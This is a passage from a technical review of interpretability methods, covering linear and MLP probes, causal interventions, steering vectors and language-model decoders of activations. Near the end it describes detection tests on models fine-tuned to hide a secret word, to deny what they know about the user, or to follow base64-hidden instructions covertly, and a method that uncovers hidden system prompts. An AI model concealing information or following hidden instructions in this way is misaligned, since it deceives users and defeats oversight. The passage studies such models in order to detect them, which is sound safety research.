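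Finally, the information may be missing. Lee and colleagues warn that a linear probe's failure doesn't establish this, and a richer probe is the natural next test. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) tested how well vision models represent physical quantities in images. Linear probes became much less accurate for the most intense cases. So did a two-layer MLP and a small transformer on DINOv3-base, the model that had done best with linear probes. This suggests that the model's vectors barely distinguish the intense cases, but it rules out only codes that those probes could have learned from the available examples. The probe for a magnitude-coded sequence shows that a decoder can be simple and still be something an ordinary MLP can't learn.

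*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examined vectors that make a language model perform a task when added to its activations. The logit lens missed the answer in ten cases, and an MLP probe recovered it in five of them. Because the logit lens uses the model's fixed output step, a linear probe trained to find the answer might also have recovered some of those five.

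## How often does a richer probe change the conclusion?

The cases in the previous section became known because a richer probe found something surprising, so we can't use them to estimate how often that happens. Studies that trained linear and MLP probes on the same activations as a routine check are better evidence. In most of those from 2025 and 2026, the MLP changed the scores slightly but not the main conclusion. However, several of these comparisons were unlikely to show a gap, because the linear probe was already near-perfect, the MLP had few training examples, or the researchers had picked the layer where the linear probe did best.

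### Linear and MLP probes on the same activations

Li and Subramani compared the two kinds of probe in their study of lexemes and inflection. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* compared them for the direction an observer faces after a series of turns described in text. Three other studies from 2026 cover quite different properties.

*Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined four models that take speech as input. Speakers had recorded the same sentences in seven styles, such as happy, sad and whispered, and the probes had to identify the style. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (Garg and Shani, 2026) studied the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Garg and Shani trained probes to name a spatial relation in a caption, such as "on", then swapped the relation word for another and checked whether the probe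 named the new relation. Their score is the share of edited captions on which the probe did so, minus the share expected by chance. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) used probes to predict whether a proposed answer to a medical exam question is correct.

| Study | Models | Property | MLP hidden units | Test data | MLP minus linear probe |
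|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Subramani | 25 language models | Lexeme and inflection | 64 | Held-out examples in six languages | Selectivity lower on average, lexeme accuracy slightly higher |
| Koduru and colleagues | Four audio models, 19 layers | Speaking style | 256 | Each speaker left out in turn | −4.1 to +0.4 points, mean −1.0 |
| Garg and Shani | CLIP text encoder | Spatial relation | 256, then 128 | Edited captions of new images | +17 points in layer 2, +2 in the last layer |
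| *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* | Several language and vision-language models | Direction faced after turning | Not reported | Held-out examples | Higher, size not reported |
| Mishra and colleagues | Four language models | Correctness of a medical answer | 128 | 100 new exam questions | +0.037 AUROC on average |

Only the CLIP comparison leads to a noticeably different conclusion. The linear probe's score never exceeded 0.11 at the layers Garg and Shani list, which on its own suggests that the relation is hardly readable anywhere. The MLP scored 0.21 in layer 2 but fell to 0.05 by layer 10, which suggests that the relation is fairly accessible in the early layers but not in later ones.

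Garg and Shani emphasise that neither probe reached their baseline at any layer. The baseline, a linear probe on a bag of words (a count of each word in the caption), scored 0.36. An MLP on the same word counts scored only 0.22, about the same as the MLP on layer 2. Their main claim is about the last layer, and it holds for both probes, since the linear probe scored 0.07 there and the MLP scored 0.09.

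The choice of token mattered far more than the choice of probe. These CLIP scores all come from the vector of the end-of-caption marker. A linear probe scored 0.93 out of a possible 0.94 on the vectors of the relation word.

In the viewpoint study, both kinds of probe did better on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also takes images, than on the text-only LLaMA2-7B. Both probes' accuracy on Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose through layer 20 and then fell. The MLPs' higher accuracy doesn't show that the models store the orientation nonlinearly. The text states the direction and angle of each turn. An observer who turns right by 90° ends up facing the same way as one who turns left by 270°, and turning right by 270° or left by 90° gives the opposite view. If a model stores only the direction and angle, as separate linear features, reading the orientation from them is the exclusive-or problem again, which an MLP can solve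 even if the model never computed the orientation.

Mishra and colleagues concluded that the MLP extracts no meaningful additional signal, because its confidence interval overlapped the linear probe's in 15 of 16 combinations of model and writing style. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each test used only 200 statements and the reported intervals for the linear probe are about 0.12 wide. Two probes could easily differ by 0.05 and still have overlapping intervals. As they note, overlapping intervals don't show that two results are equal. Comparing the two probes statement by statement would have been more sensitive. The MLP's average gain of 0.037 is small but may be real.

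### What a negative gap can mean

A large enough MLP can represent any linear probe. So if a trained MLP scores lower than a linear probe on the same vectors, the cause must be the MLP's training, its size or the test.

Koduru and colleagues trained probes to classify seven styles using three speakers, then tested them on a fourth. The largest drop in accuracy from a linear to a nonlinear probe was from 66.0% to 61.9%, in one layer of the model Chroma-4B. The nonlinear probe had 256 hidden units, and 14 would be enough to reproduce any linear probe, so the drop doesn't mean that the layer's style information is especially linear. A flexible probe can fit the three speakers' habits more closely, which doesn't help it classify a new voice.

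In Garg and Shani's bag-of-words result, the MLP scored 0.14 below the linear probe on identical input, probably for two reasons. First, they had only about 1,200 training captions and held out a fifth of them to decide when to stop training. Second, they tested the probes on edited captions. A probe that has learned that cups are usually on tables may predict "on" even after the caption has changed to "beneath", so a better fit to the original captions can lead to more errors on the edited ones. A larger family of probes is guaranteed to do at least as well only if the test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, so even unlimited training data might not have closed this gap.

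Li and Subramani's gap is harder to interpret because it is a difference in selectivity. It equals the MLP's gain over the linear probe on the real labels minus its gain on the control labels. If an MLP raises accuracy from 80% to 82% on real labels and from 75% to 80% on control labels, the gap is −3 points, although the MLP was better on the real labels. The results for lexemes fit this pattern. For inflection, the gap was also negative on average, but it varied more and was sometimes close to zero.

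Li and Subramani interpret a negative gap as a sign that the extra capacity picks up spurious correlations. A negative gap does mean that the MLP was better at memorising, which is a reason to distrust its extra accuracy, but that accuracy may not have come from memorising. Their MLPs were also narrow for the task. An MLP with 64 hidden units is guaranteed to be able to reproduce every linear probe only for up to 32 labels, and there are far more lexemes than that.

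Both probes can also be less accurate when each label has few examples. In Turkish, the linear probe's accuracy on lexemes fell from 95% in early layers to 25% in late ones, the steepest decline of the six languages. Turkish words take many forms, most of them rare, and most errors overall were on rare words.

Researchers can largely prevent negative gaps by giving the richer probe a linear part:

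p = softmax(W h + b + W₂ ReLU(W₁ h + b₁))

They first train W and b alone, then set W₂ to zero and train everything together, so the richer probe starts with exactly the linear probe's predictions. If its validation score never improves, they can keep the starting point. If the richer probe still scored below the linear probe on the test data, the cause would be chance or a difference between the validation and test examples.

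### A ladder of decoders for function vectors

*Steerable but Not Decodable*, from April 2026, tried a series of decoders on the same activations. It studied function vectors, which make a language model perform a task without any solved examples in the prompt. To build one for antonyms, a researcher runs the model on 15 prompts with solved examples and 15 without, then averages the last token's activations at some layer over each set. The difference between the two averages is the function vector. Adding a multiple of it to the activations for a new prompt about "hot" can make the model answer "cold".

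The study covered twelve tasks and six models (the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B), for 72 model-task pairs. For each pair, the researcher tested whether a decoder could read the correct answer from the last token's activations when the model ran without the function vector. A decoder passed if, at its best layer, the answer's first token was among its top ten guesses for at least 10% of the examples.

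- The logit lens, which uses the model's own output matrix, passed in 61 pairs.
- The tuned lens first rescales and shifts each activation, with a correction trained separately for every layer. It added one pair.
- An MLP probe with 1,024 hidden units added five pairs. It had to generalise to words absent from its training data, and to beat a control task by at least five percentage points.
- In the remaining five pairs, every decoder failed.

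The control was an identical MLP trained on the same activations with the answers randomly reassigned among the inputs. These are the eleven pairs that the logit lens could not read, with the percentage of examples for which the answer was among the top ten guesses:

| Model | Task | Logit lens | MLP | MLP, control labels | First decoder to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instruct | First letter | 4.7 | 49.3 | 30.9 | Tuned lens (12.8) |
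| Llama, base | Capital of a country | 5.6 | 39.6 | 12.5 | MLP |
| Llama, base | Category of a thing | 2.3 | 44.1 | 18.4 | MLP |
| Gemma, instruct | First letter | 8.1 | 91.2 | 34.6 | MLP |
| Mistral, instruct | Capital of a country | 5.6 | 11.8 | 0.7 | MLP |
| Mistral, base | Capitalisation | 7.1 | 25.0 | 17.6 | MLP |
| Llama, base | First letter | 0.0 | 33.1 | 30.9 | None |
| Llama, base | Colour of an object | 2.4 | 82.4 | 88.2 | None |
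| Gemma, instruct | Colour of an object | 5.9 | 88.2 | 93.4 | None |
| Mistral, instruct | Colour of an object | 7.1 | 88.2 | 98.5 | None |
| Mistral, instruct | Synonym | 9.1 | 4.9 | 4.2 | None |

The control task ruled out six apparent successes, one for each model, all in reading the colours of objects from activations. The MLPs had the right colour among their ten guesses 82–88% of the time, but the control MLPs did at least as well. The task has only about eight colours, so a probe can list nearly all of them whatever the object is.

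However, the veto doesn't show that the colour is unreadable, because the control MLPs scored so close to 100% that no probe could have beaten them by much. A fairer test would count only the first guess. The logit lens didn't have to beat a control, and it passed on colours in the three other models. Some of those passes may come from the same shortcut, since a layer that ranks every colour word highly would succeed for any object.

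Three of the five pairs that no decoder could read involve colours, and the other two are near misses. For first letters in the base version of Llama, the MLP beat its control by two points rather than the required five. For synonyms in Mistral, the logit lens scored 9.1%, just below the required 10%. These five pairs don't establish the study's conclusion that decodable information is absent in some cases.

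The MLP also isn't simply a stronger probe than the logit lens. By the study's thresholds, it would have passed in only 20 of the 61 pairs that the logit lens could read. On past tenses, the logit lens succeeded on 63–100% of examples and the MLP on at most 6%. Almost every verb has its own past tense, so the correct answer for a new verb was usually a token that had never been a label in the MLP's training data. Training had therefore only pushed that token's score down. The logit lens doesn't have this problem because it uses the model's output matrix, which the model learned from vast amounts of text.

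The same limitation affects the result for capitals in Llama, where the MLP scored 39.6% in layer 2 of 32. The MLP could hardly predict a capital whose first token was missing from its training labels, so its correct answers probably come from capitals that share a first token with one in the training data. This makes them weak evidence that such an early layer contains the capitals.

The most convincing success is reading first letters from Gemma. Near the end of the network, the MLP scored 91% and its control only 35%, so the letter is readable there, although not with the output matrix. But the comparison didn't include a linear probe trained on the answers, so even this result doesn't show that the letter is stored nonlinearly.

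### What a null result leaves possible

If an MLP finds no more than a linear probe, that result applies only to those two probes, their training examples and their input vectors. Koduru and colleagues concluded from their comparison that the linear probes were close to the limit of what anyone could decode at the tested layers, but their own results for Chroma-4B contradict this.

At the entry to one of Chroma's components, the linear probe identified 57% of styles and the MLP 56%. Twelve layers later, a linear probe identified 80%. Those layers compute their output from the vectors at the entry, so running them and then applying the linear probe is also a way of decoding the entry vectors. Both probes at the entry therefore missed much of the style information that could be decoded from those vectors. One possible reason is that the researchers averaged each layer's vectors over time before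 probing, which discards the order of sounds. They also used only the vectors at audio tokens, and other vectors may have held some of the information. The style may also have been in a form that an MLP with 256 units couldn't learn from these recordings.

Function vectors provide a similar argument. The researcher adds the same vector whatever object the prompt mentions, so the vector contains no information about which object it is. With the vector added, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma named the right colour in 90% of cases. The activations across the prompt must therefore contain enough information to work out the colour, even though no decoder on the ladder demonstrably found it at the last token.

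The relation is probably still present in CLIP too. Its text encoder processes captions from left to right, and Nikolaou and colleagues proved that in this type of network the last vector almost always identifies the whole text. The word "Destroy" in the title of Garg and Shani's paper is accurate only for decoders of limited power, such as the two they tried.

A null result is more informative if the same MLP can find a known nonlinear property in the same vectors. Researchers can construct such a property by taking two properties that linear probes read well and labelling each example with their exclusive-or. If the MLP can't learn this label from the available examples, its failure to find anything else means little. If it can, a null result makes a code of similar complexity less likely, but doesn't rule out one that takes many hidden units to decode, like the sequences stored by magnitude.

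### Which properties, layers and probes get tested

Many of the properties in these studies are stated outright in the input. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* probed for relations in sentences such as "The cup is above the table", and linear probes were near-perfect, so the MLP did not improve on them. The direction and angle of a turn are also stated in the input, and linear probes read them with over 99% accuracy in most layers. The same is largely true of inflection, where linear probes usually exceeded 90%. An MLP can score higher only where the linear probe leaves room for improvement, as it did in the viewpoint study and the early layers of CLIP, where the MLP did score higher. Room for improvement does not guarantee a higher MLP score, as the entry layer in Chroma shows.

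Researchers can also miss a gap between linear and nonlinear probes if they compare them at only some layers. Mishra and colleagues compared the probes only at the layer where the linear probe did best on textbook-style questions. Koduru and colleagues tested the MLP at 19 of the 212 layers they probed, mainly those at boundaries between components and those where linear accuracy peaked. Garg and Shani compared the probes throughout the network and found the largest gap in layer 2, where the linear probe did poorly. A researcher looking for nonlinear codes would start with layers where the linear probe does poorly.

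The MLPs had between 64 and 1,024 units in their first hidden layer, but the amount of training data probably limited what they could learn more than their size did. In the medical study, an MLP on Llama-3-8B's 4,096 activations had more than half a million weights and at most 800 labelled statements to learn from. Regularisation and early stopping limit overfitting, but they also make the probe less likely to learn a complicated rule.

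Researchers made most of these comparisons to defend results from linear probes. Those who find a large gap are likely to write a different paper, with the nonlinear code as its main finding, as Li and colleagues did for Othello. Richer probes therefore probably matter more often than routine checks suggest, but less often than the well-known cases suggest. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to choose a broad list of properties and layers in advance, including ones where linear probes fail, and publish every comparison.

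## Does the model itself use what only a nonlinear probe can read?

A probe can read a property from a network's activations even if the network's later layers don't use it. In the last two layers of one Othello network, for example, linear probes read the board almost perfectly, but changing the board representation there had no effect on the predicted moves. Success with a richer probe is even weaker evidence that the network uses a property, because the probe can combine information that the network never combines, such as the subjects and verbs from different sentences in the Pythia experiment.

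### Does it matter whether the model uses the property?

Hewitt argues that finding a property in a network is often useful even if the network doesn't use it. People rarely use a large pretrained network only for the predictions it learned to make. They train it further or build it into other systems, where a property it doesn't use now may become important. Knowing what is easy to extract from the original network therefore helps researchers understand many models at once. He accepts that someone who cares about the predictions of one network needs to know what causes them.

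*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses that second case. It warns that complex probes may find features the network doesn't use and recommends changing the representation to see whether the network's performance changes.

These positions conflict only if one result has to support both kinds of claim. A hospital that wants to detect wrong medical answers can use any probe that works on new questions. Someone who claims that the model chooses its answers by checking a particular fact needs evidence from an intervention. Hewitt's argument also supports rich probes less than simple ones, because if an MLP can extract a property equally well from the raw text, the network has done little to make that property easier to extract.

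### Exclusive-ors that nobody asked for

Even linear probes can read properties for which a language model has no apparent use. One experiment with Meta's LLaMA-2-13B used statements about the locations of cities and their negations, such as "The city of Chicago is not in Madagascar". Each began with "Alice:" or "Bob:". Linear probes used the model's vector at the final full stop to predict an exclusive-or, namely whether the speaker was Alice or the statement contained "not", but not both. They were almost always right, as they were for the other exclusive-ors in the experiment.

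If the model stored the two properties only as separate activations, no linear probe could read their exclusive-or, but a small interaction between them is enough to make it readable. Let a be 1 when Alice is present and b be 1 when "not" is present, with each 0 otherwise. Suppose the network adds a vector u for Alice, but adds u + e when "not" is also present, perhaps because the two properties compete for the same attention heads. If e points in a new direction, the activations along it are proportional to ab. The exclusive-or equals a + b − 2ab, so a linear probe can read it, provided little else varies along e.

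A small network shows how easily this happens. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained 1,000 ReLU units to compute the "and" of every pair among 100 yes-or-no inputs, of which three were on at a time. Each unit ended up with one of two weights for each input, roughly 0.1 or −0.25, apparently at random. For any two inputs a and b, the units therefore fall into four groups. With a constant of 0.05, and ignoring the other inputs, their outputs are:

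| a | b | 0.1 for both | 0.1 for a, −0.25 for b | −0.25 for a, 0.1 for b | −0.25 for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the outer two groups, subtracting the middle two, and multiplying the result by four gives "and". Because the four columns are linearly independent, a linear probe can also produce any other function of a and b from them. For the exclusive-or, it multiplies the sum of the middle two groups by 6.67 and subtracts 13.33 times the last group. Newgas never trained the network to compute exclusive-ors, and a first layer frozen at random weights allowed similar readouts. The other inputs add noise, which averages out over many units as long as few inputs are on.

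Random layers alone probably don't explain the LLaMA result, because the experimenter rejected that explanation after repeating the test with the model's weights shuffled. Training may instead give the model many useful features that each depend slightly on both properties, and a probe can add them up. Nobody has confirmed this. The effect isn't universal. In a test on another model, linear probes read both the speaker and the sentiment of a product review with over 90% accuracy, but read the exclusive-or of the two with at most 75%.

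These accidental features could make a probe fail if it is trained on too narrow a dataset. Suppose we train a probe to recognise Alice using only statements without "not". Let s be 1 for Alice and −1 for Bob. Let x be the value along the exclusive-or direction, which equals s without "not" and −s with it. On the training data, s and x are identical, so the probe weights them equally. Its score, s + x, is 2s on those statements but zero on every statement with "not". If the value along the exclusive-or direction is only half as large, x/2, the probe also gives it half the weight, so the score is s + x/4. This is 1.25s without "not" and 0.75s with it, so the probe still works.

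The second case seems closer to what happens in practice. In LLaMA, the exclusive-or appeared only along directions with much less variation than those for the speaker and "not". In Newgas's network, the largest readout weight for the exclusive-or was 13.33, compared with 4 for a single input, so a probe with a penalty on large weights would tend to learn the single input instead.

There is better evidence of why a network computes an exclusive-or when its task requires one. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026), transformers learned a cellular automaton, rule 150, in which a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are 1. After the first layer, linear probes could partly read the neighbours but were at chance on the exclusive-or. After the second layer, they read it with 98.4% accuracy. The correct output depends on the exclusive-or,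 so we know why the network computes it. The LLaMA probes had similar accuracy even though the correct output did not depend on the exclusive-or.

### Testing a hypothesis with interchange interventions

To show that a model uses a property, researchers need a hypothesis about what should happen when they change that property. In causal abstraction, the hypothesis is an algorithm with intermediate variables. The network counts as implementing the algorithm if changing the part of its activations matched to a variable has the same effect on the output as changing that variable in the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines how much this test depends on how researchers match activations to variables.

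One of their tasks, hierarchical equality, presents four objects. The answer is "yes" if both the first pair and the second pair match, or if neither does. An obvious algorithm computes L, whether the first pair matches, and R, whether the second does, and then checks whether L equals R. Consider these two inputs:

| Input | Objects | L | R | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | red, red, blue, green | true | false | no |
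| Source | red, blue, green, green | false | true | no |

If we run the algorithm on the base input but replace L with its value from the source, L and R are both false and the answer becomes "yes". To perform the same interchange intervention on a network, a researcher records a layer's activations for both inputs and applies an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, to each. Some of the resulting coordinates stand for L. The researcher copies these from the source to the base, converts the result back to activations with φ⁻¹, and runs the rest of the network. The network passes if it now answers "yes", which it can't do by copying the source's answer, because that was "no".

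Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests on held-out pairs in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Researchers usually find φ by training it to maximise agreement between the two outputs while the network's weights stay fixed. They must choose a family for φ, just as they choose a family V for a probe. If φ leaves the activations unchanged, each variable must occupy its own neurons. If φ is a rotation, a variable can occupy any set of perpendicular directions, and if φ is nonlinear, the arrangement can be curved.

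### The non-linear representation dilemma

An intervention seems safer than a rich probe because the network's own layers have to produce the new answer. But Sutter and colleagues proved that this protection disappears when φ can be any invertible function. For any algorithm that solves the task, there is then an alignment map with which the network passes every test, under these assumptions:

- There are only countably many possible inputs, as with text.
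- Every layer is one-to-one.
- At every layer, each possible output has at least one activation vector that produces it.
- The order of the algorithm's steps fits the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that use values from actual inputs or from earlier interventions of the same kind. It holds because the alignment map φ can act as a lookup table that contains both the algorithm and the ways to make the network output each answer. Every input has its own activation vector, so φ can identify the input and write the value of any variable into the chosen coordinates. Swapping these coordinates creates a combination that usually corresponds to no actual input. φ⁻¹ is unconstrained on such combinations, so it can map them to activation vectors that produce the required answers.

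An unrestricted alignment map can recover the input, as an unrestricted decoder can. Because the map also determines the activations that go back into the network, every algorithm for the task passes the test. Mutual information gives every layer of a one-to-one network the same score for a closely related reason. Both results become informative only after researchers restrict the functions allowed. Sutter and colleagues call the choice of restriction a dilemma because linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes nonlinearly, while sufficiently flexible maps find variables that the network doesn't use.

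A proof that an alignment map exists does not show that training can find it, so they also ran experiments, using rotations and RevNets (neural networks designed to be invertible) as alignment maps. On hierarchical equality, they tested a small trained three-layer MLP. With rotations, accuracy for the variables L and R fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the network stored them mainly in earlier layers. With a RevNet, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer. In networks with random weights, the most complex map they tried still achieved over 80% accuracy.

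The results for language models were more extreme. In indirect object identification, a model reads a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The algorithm records in one variable whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned, then outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues reached 100% intervention accuracy on untrained Pythia models of every size they tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. These models could not perform the task, so the map must have supplied the computation. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

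The complexity of the map was more informative than its accuracy. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer RevNet was nearly perfect at every stage, even before training, but one- and two-layer RevNets became perfect only as training progressed. Rotations were nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. Training therefore appears to have made the variable easier to find and change. Description length showed a similar difference between trained and untrained networks. Sutter and colleagues leaned toward reading their result as support for a linear representation, but said they could not justify this formally.

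They also trained a map on one set of names and tested it on others, and the intervention accuracy was low. A map that had found a general variable for the order of the names should have worked on the new names too. Researchers who use flexible maps should therefore test them on vocabulary not used in training and run the same procedure on an untrained network. Passing these controls does not prove that the model uses the variable, but a map that fails them gives no good reason to think so.

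### Parasite features in linear maps

Restricting φ to linear maps doesn't fully solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a linear map can connect two unrelated directions in a network, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that changes the output, and make them look like one variable.

Their thought experiment starts with a language model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are". The model has a direction n that controls the verb, with negative values for "is" and positive values for "are". We add a neuron g that is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones, but give it no outgoing weights, so it cannot affect anything. Since "the man" and "the woman" are both singular, (g, n) is (−1, −1) for "the man" and (1, −1) for "the woman".

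Now let the alignment map be φ(g, n) = (g, n − g), which is linear and invertible. It maps "the man" to (−1, 0) and "the woman" to (1, −2). Copying the first coordinate from "the woman" to "the man" gives (1, 0), which φ⁻¹ maps to g = 1 and n = 1. The model now predicts "are", so the intervention makes it look as if a feminine subject takes a plural verb, although the model never uses the gender neuron. Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature.

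They proved that an invertible linear map can always do this if the two directions are not parallel and the inputs are sufficiently well separated:

gap / spread > (max + δₛ) / 2δ_d

Here one class of input lies above δ_d on the distinguishing direction and the other lies below −δ_d, and *spread* is the largest difference within a class. On the steering direction, the output is fixed above δₛ and below −δₛ, *max* is the farthest any input lies from zero, and *gap* is the smallest distance between an input and a threshold. A small spread ensures that copying from an input of the same class doesn't change the output. A similar theorem holds for rotations, but its conditions are stricter because a rotation cannot amplify the difference between the classes.

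The same thing happens in real models without an added neuron. Sutter and colleagues took Pythia-1b, which handles both gender and number agreement well, and trained alignment maps to make singular masculine subjects lead to singular verbs and singular feminine subjects lead to plural ones. Rotations of the activations had some effect, but rotations followed by an invertible linear map on just two coordinates changed the verb strongly across layers.

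In a plot of these two coordinates, the inputs separated by gender along one diagonal, while the predicted verb changed along the other. For genuine number agreement, the two directions could line up, and singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs. An intervention that moves an input to where similar inputs normally lie is much better evidence of what the model uses than one that moves it elsewhere.

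A parasite feature can imitate a plausible variable as well as an implausible one, such as gender agreement in English verbs. To add 27 and 64, people carry a one from the units to the tens. If a model does the same, copying "no carry" from another sum should change its answer from 91 to 81. A search over rotations had found no such variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but a search over the slightly larger family found one in layer 20. When Sutter and colleagues removed the two coordinates from the activations, accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of directions left it at 99.12% on average. Language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so the small drop doesn't by itself prove that the model doesn't use the coordinates.

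In a more convincing test, Sutter and colleagues trained new maps to make the carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 9 instead of 10. Every map worked in at least 96.6% of cases. No sensible method of addition has a carry worth seven, so the success with ten is weak evidence that the model uses the carry they found. The model may still represent a carry in another form. Like control tasks for probes, tests with absurd algorithms measure how often the method succeeds when the hypothesis is false.

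### What the gap between decoders predicts about steering

Most researchers who want to change a model's behaviour use a simpler intervention, a steering vector. They build it like a function vector, but from prompts with and without a target answer, and add it to new activations. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tests whether two decoders can predict when this works. One is the logit lens, and the other uses an MLP to correct the activations before applying the model's output step. The difference in their accuracy is called the probe gap.

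These are the results for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 26 layers, in percent. Each decoder's score comes from its best layer:

| Task | Model's own accuracy | Logit lens | MLP | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences, such as weekdays | 77.8 | 71.1 | 95.4 | 24.3 |
| Arithmetic | 65.7 | 68.6 | 90.4 | 21.8 |
| Opposites, plurals and past tenses | 62.3 | 51.2 | 64.7 | 13.5 |
| Analogies | 71.6 | 45.1 | 62.9 | 17.7 |
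| Geography | 60.1 | 28.0 | 100.0 | 72.0 |

By layer 15, the MLP had passed 50% on sequences, geography and arithmetic, while the logit lens still scored zero on all five tasks. Steering had no effect at that layer and worked only in later layers where the logit lens could read some answers. Billa distinguishes three situations. If both decoders fail, no steering method should work. If only the MLP succeeds, the information is present but an ordinary steering vector fails. If the logit lens succeeds, the steering vector usually works.

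To compare different concepts fairly, Billa built pairs of answer classes with similar prompts and equal numbers of examples. Across 24 of these pairs, the logit lens's best score had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the strongest steering effect, depending on which of five models was tested. Some of this correlation arises because concepts that the lens cannot read at all also don't respond to steering. Among concepts scoring above 10%, the correlation was about 0.5 on two smaller models and 0.84 to 0.93 on the other three. The gap itself is less well tested as a predictor, since Billa did not try nonlinear steering on the concepts that supposedly need it.

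A large gap also doesn't show that the model encodes the answer nonlinearly. The logit lens is only one fixed linear decoder, and a linear probe trained on the labels was over 93% accurate in every layer, including early ones where steering had no effect. For geography, a trained linear correction to the lens raised its accuracy from 26.0% to 69.8% in layer 22, the layer where steering worked best. The MLP probe answered all the geography questions correctly, while the model itself got only 60.1% right, so the probe may have learned some of the answers from its training examples.

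The logit lens measures whether an answer already has the form that the output step needs. A steering vector in that form can change the output directly, while the effect of a vector in another form depends on what the remaining layers do with it. The logit lens's failure in layer 15 therefore doesn't mean that Gemma ignores the information there, because the model's later correct answers have to come from that layer's activations. Steering can also work where the logit lens fails, since function vectors can make a model give answers that the lens cannot read.

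## What changes when the decoder is itself a language model?

An MLP probe predicts only the property its training labels define, such as whether a square on a board holds a disc. Since 2024, several groups have trained language models to take another model's activations as input and describe them in words. Researchers can use these decoders to answer questions they didn't plan for, but the decoders have also learned grammar, facts and arithmetic from their own training. This makes it harder than with a smaller probe to tell whether an answer came from the model under study or from the decoder.

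### Training a language model to read activations

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced the task of answering open-ended questions about activations. Each training example combines a set of activations, a question and the correct answer. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the activations come from running the target model (the one under study) on a prompt that gives it some attribute, and a commercial language model writes the prompts, questions and answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) quotes an example in which a user asks the assistant to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics. The question is how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer mentions paradoxes involving quantum mechanics.

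The decoder usually starts as a copy of the target model. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by the question, and Pan and colleagues replaced the placeholders' vectors at the first layer with the target's activations. Training leaves the target unchanged and adjusts the decoder's weights to reduce the usual loss for supervised fine-tuning:

L = −Σ log₂ p(aₜ | activations, question, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

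Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the tokens of the correct answer. The loss is the same cross-entropy used to train a probe, but with whole sentences as labels. Pan and colleagues reported that their decoder beat competitive probing baselines at tasks with known answers, such as uncovering hidden system prompts.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained on about a million examples of more varied kinds. They added yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, and a task in which the decoder sees the activations of up to 20 consecutive tokens and must predict the text just before or after them. They also changed how the activations enter the decoder. After its second layer, they add the target's activation v to the decoder's own vector h at the placeholder:

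h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h, whichever layer v came from. Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles only on activations from the original target models, then tested them on models that researchers had fine-tuned to hide something:

- In Taboo, each of 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B had learned to hint at its own secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for a method based on the logit lens.
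- Other copies of Gemma had learned to assume that the user was a man, or a woman, and to deny knowing it. The oracle beat a method based on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a dictionary of learned features.
- A version of Llama-3.3-70B had learned to follow instructions in its prompts written in base64, a standard text encoding, without revealing them. The oracle scored 59% and a logit-lens method 52%.
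- Six models had learned to give bad medical advice, give risky financial advice or promote dangerous sports. The oracle received the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the same prompt, and an AI agent used its answers to guess what had changed. The oracle and an existing method for analysing such differences both averaged about 2 points out of 5, which means that the agent identified the kind of advice.

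All these baselines use the target's internals. Karvonen and colleagues also compared the oracle with methods that use only prompts and replies, such as having the target continue a user message that begins "The secret is". With those methods included, the oracle matched or beat the best baseline on three of the four tasks.

### Decoders that need no questions

InversionView, a method that Huang, Panwar and colleagues published in 2024, asks which inputs a representation treats as the same. For an activation z, it looks for every input x′ whose activation f(x′) at the same place in the network lies within a small distance ε of z:

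{x′ : distance(f(x′), z) ≤ ε}

A language model trained on the target's activations proposes candidate inputs. The researcher runs each one through the target and keeps those whose activations are close enough to z. Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers and the input is 37 + 48. If the remaining candidates have different tens digits, as in 17 + 28 and 67 + 58, but always have the units digits 7 and 8, the activation encodes the units digits but not the tens digits.

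The decoder's own knowledge does less harm here because every candidate must pass a check against the target network, though the decoder can still miss inputs that belong in the set. The result also depends on ε, since in a one-to-one network only the original input remains when ε is zero. A set with a single member shows only that the network distinguishes this input from all others, which a strong cipher also does without making anything easy to read.

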